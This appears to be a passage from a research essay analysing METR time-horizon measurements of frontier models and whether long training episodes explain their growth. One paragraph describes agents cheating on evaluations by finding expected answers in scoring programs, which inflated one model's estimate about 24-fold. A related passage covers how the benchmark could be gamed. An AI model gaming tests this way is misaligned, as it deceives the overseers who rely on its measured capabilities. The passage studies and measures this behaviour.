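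The imitation study comes closest to separating the effect of run length from the effect of the amount of training data. Raising the cutoff from 12K to 16K tokens took 43% more training time and produced no more successes, so extra training tokens don't automatically help. Dang and colleagues also continued training the finished 8K model on a random quarter of the eligible runs, about 9,800, cut at 12K. Successful attempts rose from 97 to 116, compared with 111 for the model trained from the beginning on all the runs up to 12K. Part of this gain may come from two further passes over the data rather than from the longer runs.

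They also continued training the 8K model on all the eligible runs, cut at 16K. It then succeeded on 123 attempts, versus 110 for the model trained to copy 16K tokens from the start. The model therefore learned more from the later parts of long runs after it had learned the earlier parts, much as Motwani's model learned longer chains better after shorter ones. When they continued training on a random half of those runs instead, it succeeded on 121, so the other half added almost nothing.

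## What the growth of frontier models' time horizons shows about their training

The agents in the training studies were far weaker than frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. METR has measured the time horizons of frontier models from GPT-2 onward, and the newest can do work that takes a person days. If their developers trained them only on short episodes, the short-episode view is largely right. Developers rarely publish their episode lengths, so most of the evidence is indirect.

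### From two seconds to a work week

The estimates in the table come from three METR task suites. Those up to Claude Opus 4.5 use the original suite, the next two use the larger suite of January 2026, and the last uses a suite that METR introduced in November 2026.

| Released | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | under 1 second |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |
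| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | just over 1 hour |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | – |
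| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | – |

The uncertainty in the estimates grew along with the horizons. A researcher behind the measure wrote for METR that the error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. That model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures to judge its upper limit from.

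In February, *AGI Progress Journal* (akimakimov, 2026) recorded METR's first estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon, 14.5 hours. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. The shallower curves had reached 50% success at longer task lengths, and METR's task suite had too few very long tasks to reveal the error. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

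The November suite has tasks that should take people much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That figure is much less certain than the 2025 figures because the human times are mostly estimates.

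### When growth sped up

| Period | Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, January 2026 suite | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some of this acceleration comes from METR's change of task suite in January 2026, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. This made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. The 89-day figure also covers a short period, so a few models have a large effect on it. The later figure of 3.6 months is closer to the roughly four months that the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated earlier in 2026.

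Time horizons began growing faster after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in December 2024. Lee gives o1 a horizon of 40 minutes, and GPT-4's was 4 minutes on the January 2026 suite. That tenfold increase took 21 months, a doubling about every six months, which is close to the old pace. The doubling time was under four months from o1 to GPT-5, which Lee puts at 3 hours, and three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6.

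Time horizons didn't grow unusually fast from GPT-4 to the first reasoning model. They grew faster in 2025, when developers were also training models to use tools over many steps. This timing fits the long-episode view slightly better, particularly if Fithian is right that horizons are easier to lengthen below half an hour than above it. But the comparison uses only four models, and a different starting model would change the first doubling time.

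### Models trained on single answers

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with a paper on its training. In the main stage of its reinforcement learning, R1 wrote one answer to a problem in mathematics, programming or another subject with checkable answers. A program scored the answer, and the episode ended. R1 used no tools, so it never practiced reacting to the result of an earlier command.

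METR added R1 to its series in March 2025. R1's horizon was in the tens of minutes, below the 59 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leader at the time. R1 could therefore handle agent tasks with many steps after reinforcement learning on single-step episodes. This is evidence against the strictest long-episode view, which holds that an agent has to practice on tasks as long as its target tasks.

Although each of R1's training episodes was a single step, its answers often ran to thousands of tokens. The agent in the earlier file-conversion example finished a 56-minute task in 12,000 tokens, so some of R1's agent runs may have been no longer than its training answers. The case shows that training on one step can transfer to tasks with many steps, but it doesn't clearly show transfer from short outputs to long ones.

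Pretraining could also account for much of the result. R1 shares its pretrained network with DeepSeek-V3, which METR also measured. Each model's estimate has error bars of about a factor of two, so comparing them could reveal only a large effect of reinforcement learning. Any difference could also come partly from the written examples R1 trained on before the reinforcement learning.

Reasoning models from the same period could have very different horizons. A comment in the forum thread *tdko's shortform* reports METR's estimate of 39 minutes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 90 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. The commenter considered Gemini a good model otherwise, but noted that it had never scored especially well on SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark. Differences in agentic coding practice may explain the gap, although none of the three developers has published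 the lengths of its training episodes.

A comparison of two OpenAI models points the other way. GPT-5.3-Codex belongs to a line that OpenAI trains specifically for coding agents. Before the March correction, METR estimated its time horizon at 6.5 hours and that of the more general GPT-5.2 at 6.6 hours. Two months of further work on a specialized coding model brought no measurable gain. But the confidence intervals are wide enough to hide a 50% gain, and OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5.2 on agentic coding too.

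### Whether the gains were even

The two views also imply different changes in agents' success curves. If agents only became more reliable at each step, their 50% and 80% horizons should grow by the same factor. If they gained skills that only long tasks need, they should improve most on long tasks, so the 50% horizon should grow faster than the 80% one.

Success rates have to be compared as odds, because an agent that already passes 90% of short tasks has little room to improve. On METR's curve, if all horizons grow by the same factor, the odds of success also rise by a constant factor at every task length. In METR's early data, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, which fits this pattern. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, though, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 4.9 and the 80% horizon by a factor of only 1.8.

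Each model's 50% and 80% time horizons, t₅₀ and t₈₀, determine its curve. The slope is β = ln 4 / ln(t₅₀/t₈₀), which gives 1.01 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.58 for Opus 4.5. The table shows the success rates on those curves.

| Model | 10-minute task | 1-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 50% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 66% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 71% | 43% |
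| Opus 4.5, if it had kept Claude 3.7's slope | 97% | 83% | 37% |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.2 on ten-minute tasks and 6.2 on eight-hour tasks. At face value, this is the pattern the long-episode view predicts.

There are good reasons not to take the tilt at face value. METR warns that when a model improves at tasks it usually fails, its 80% horizon can fall even if it does as well as before on easier tasks, because the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve. Failures on very easy tasks and noise in the fitted slopes could also explain part of the tilt.

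Claude 3.7's success rate may have fallen sharply on longer tasks partly because of their subject rather than their length. According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, the model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none of the six lasting two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on cybersecurity because the skill is dangerous. If so, a later model could look much better at long tasks just by knowing more about cybersecurity.

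OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed OpenAI's research tasks on their own in March and October 2026. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person, which gives success rates by task length without fitting a curve to METR's tasks.

| Estimated human time | March | October | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 times |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 times |

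The agents' odds of success improved somewhat more on the longer tasks, but their failure rate under the half-life model fell by a factor of 1.9 in both groups. The model defines this rate as −ln S divided by task length, where S is the success rate.

The choice of curve matters more for short tasks, where these figures include no data. If we take the middle of each group as its length, a logistic curve gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which would mean that the agents hardly improved on easy tasks. A Weibull curve gives 3 minutes in March and 10 minutes in October, which would mean that their 80% horizon tripled.

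The success of OpenAI's agents depended more on the kind of work than on its length. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models to users. If researchers gave agents more long monitoring jobs in October than in March, success on long tasks would have risen even if the agents had not become more skilled.

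A tilt in the curve is only weak evidence for long-episode training, and an even stretch is only weak evidence against it. Short episodes could teach abilities that happen to matter most in long tasks, which would tilt the curve. Long episodes could make an agent more reliable at every step, which would stretch it evenly.

### Other ways to raise a horizon

Developers could raise METR's estimates by training on tasks similar to METR's, whatever their length. *How to game the METR plot* notes that most of the progress in time horizons in 2025 was between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Descriptions of those tasks are public, and many are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs. A developer could write or buy similar tasks, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's estimated horizon. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this deliberately,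 but says that OpenAI openly aims its Codex models at cybersecurity and machine learning.

In the comments, another reader shows that a small increase in success rate can produce a much longer time horizon. Opus 4.5 completed 75% of METR's tasks overall, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%. By the reader's count, METR's method gave Opus 4.5 a horizon about twice as long as GPT-5's and three times as long as o3's.

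A METR researcher replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve. The tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time, and models have completed more of them at a roughly steady rate, so many different curves would give exponential growth. Another commenter got a similar trend without assuming any curve. These replies support the trend, but they don't show whether models improved through longer practice or through practice on similar subjects. METR acknowledges that any task a program can score can also be a training task, so a test that doesn't overstate the models' abilities has to be more realistic than the developers' own training environments.

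The scaffold, the software around the model, has also changed. According to Epoch AI's data page *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most models with one general scaffold, which it modified slightly for o1. More recently, METR has tried each new model on a small set of practice tasks before choosing a scaffold. The options include Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Newer models may therefore be tested in conditions closer to their training than older ones were.

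Models also do more computation per attempt. Reasoning models use many more tokens than their predecessors, which gives them more room to check their work. METR gives each run a token limit and checks afterwards whether the limit was high enough. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra has a 50% horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes on a separate set of tasks when it can't write out its reasoning. With written reasoning and tools, its horizon on METR's tasks is 60 to 160 times longer. The two sets of tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but much of Astra's horizon evidently depends on what it does during the run.

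The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that time horizons without written reasoning might pass 7 minutes by 2028, and Astra's was probably past 15 minutes within months. This also matters because an agent that can do half an hour of human work in one step needs fewer steps for a long task, so its horizon can lengthen even if it is no more reliable per step and has had no more practice at long tasks.

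Cheating can change the estimate more than any of these. An agent trained on outcome rewards may learn to satisfy the test instead of doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and people review the ones it flags. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is equal to about 16 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. Passing a long test by cheating doesn't show that an agent can do the work, whatever the length of its training episodes.

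### What METR's tasks leave out

Some skills that could require long practice hardly affect METR's estimates. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the measure, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. None of the tasks involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize single mistakes. An agent could therefore reach a long horizon on these tasks without learning to budget effort, one of the skills that long-episode training might teach. Because most mistakes can be undone, the tasks also favor an agent that has learned in short episodes to test and repair its work.

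METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argued that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge needed for single steps. If that is still true, they should do worse on work with more dependencies, and some evidence suggests they do. In October, OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, so their 50% horizon on those tasks was probably two or three hours, far below Astra's horizon of a work week on METR's tasks. OpenAI says its models do worse on the work its employees assign them than on the checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

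Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the same comparison at 80% success. According to Faisal's account, Naam puts the horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolations of METR's trend are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Naam says the gap has been growing. Real tasks are messier, and employees' standards for success are stricter than the tests' criteria, so much of the gap may be unrelated to task length. But if the missing skills are ones developers can't easily check, training on more episodes with automatic tests won't teach them, whether the episodes are short or long.

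METR's November update includes a few tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reading and grading an argument doesn't take days, so judgment can be hard to acquire even when tasks are short.

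### How long training episodes would have had to become

The long-episode view implies that developers lengthened their training episodes about as fast as horizons grew. Horizons grew 60-fold in 21 months, from 40 minutes for o1 to 40 hours for Astra. If agents work four times as fast as people, matching episodes would have grown from 10 minutes to 10 hours. Training for 100,000 agent-hours would then cover 10,000 episodes instead of 600,000, and keeping the number of episodes constant would take 60 times as many agent-hours.

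Such an increase is possible because reinforcement learning started from a small share of training compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that this is why horizons have grown so quickly. It predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and could no longer grow faster than the total. November's doubling time of 3.6 months shows little sign of a slowdown so far.

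The growth in time horizons is a problem for Patel's claim that long episodes will slow progress. Either developers don't need episodes as long as the target tasks, or they have been able to run them. The record doesn't show which, because both would produce the same trend. KLong describes episodes of more than 12 hours as infeasible, but a frontier developer has much more compute than that project had.

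The faster pace could also have causes other than compute. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's models' benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. Anthropic could still have moved compute from pretraining to training on long episodes, but it could also have found better ways to train on short ones.

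On tasks that take people up to about half an hour, R1 gives the short-episode view some support, because it practised on single answers and could still do tasks with many steps. Above an hour, the speed-up in 2025 and the larger gains on long tasks slightly favour long-episode training. Neither is strong evidence, since a change of scaffold, or failures on six tasks that were mostly cybersecurity contests, could produce much of the same pattern. No developer of a model with a horizon of several hours has published how long the model's training episodes were, and without that information even a perfect measurement of horizons couldn't settle the dispute.
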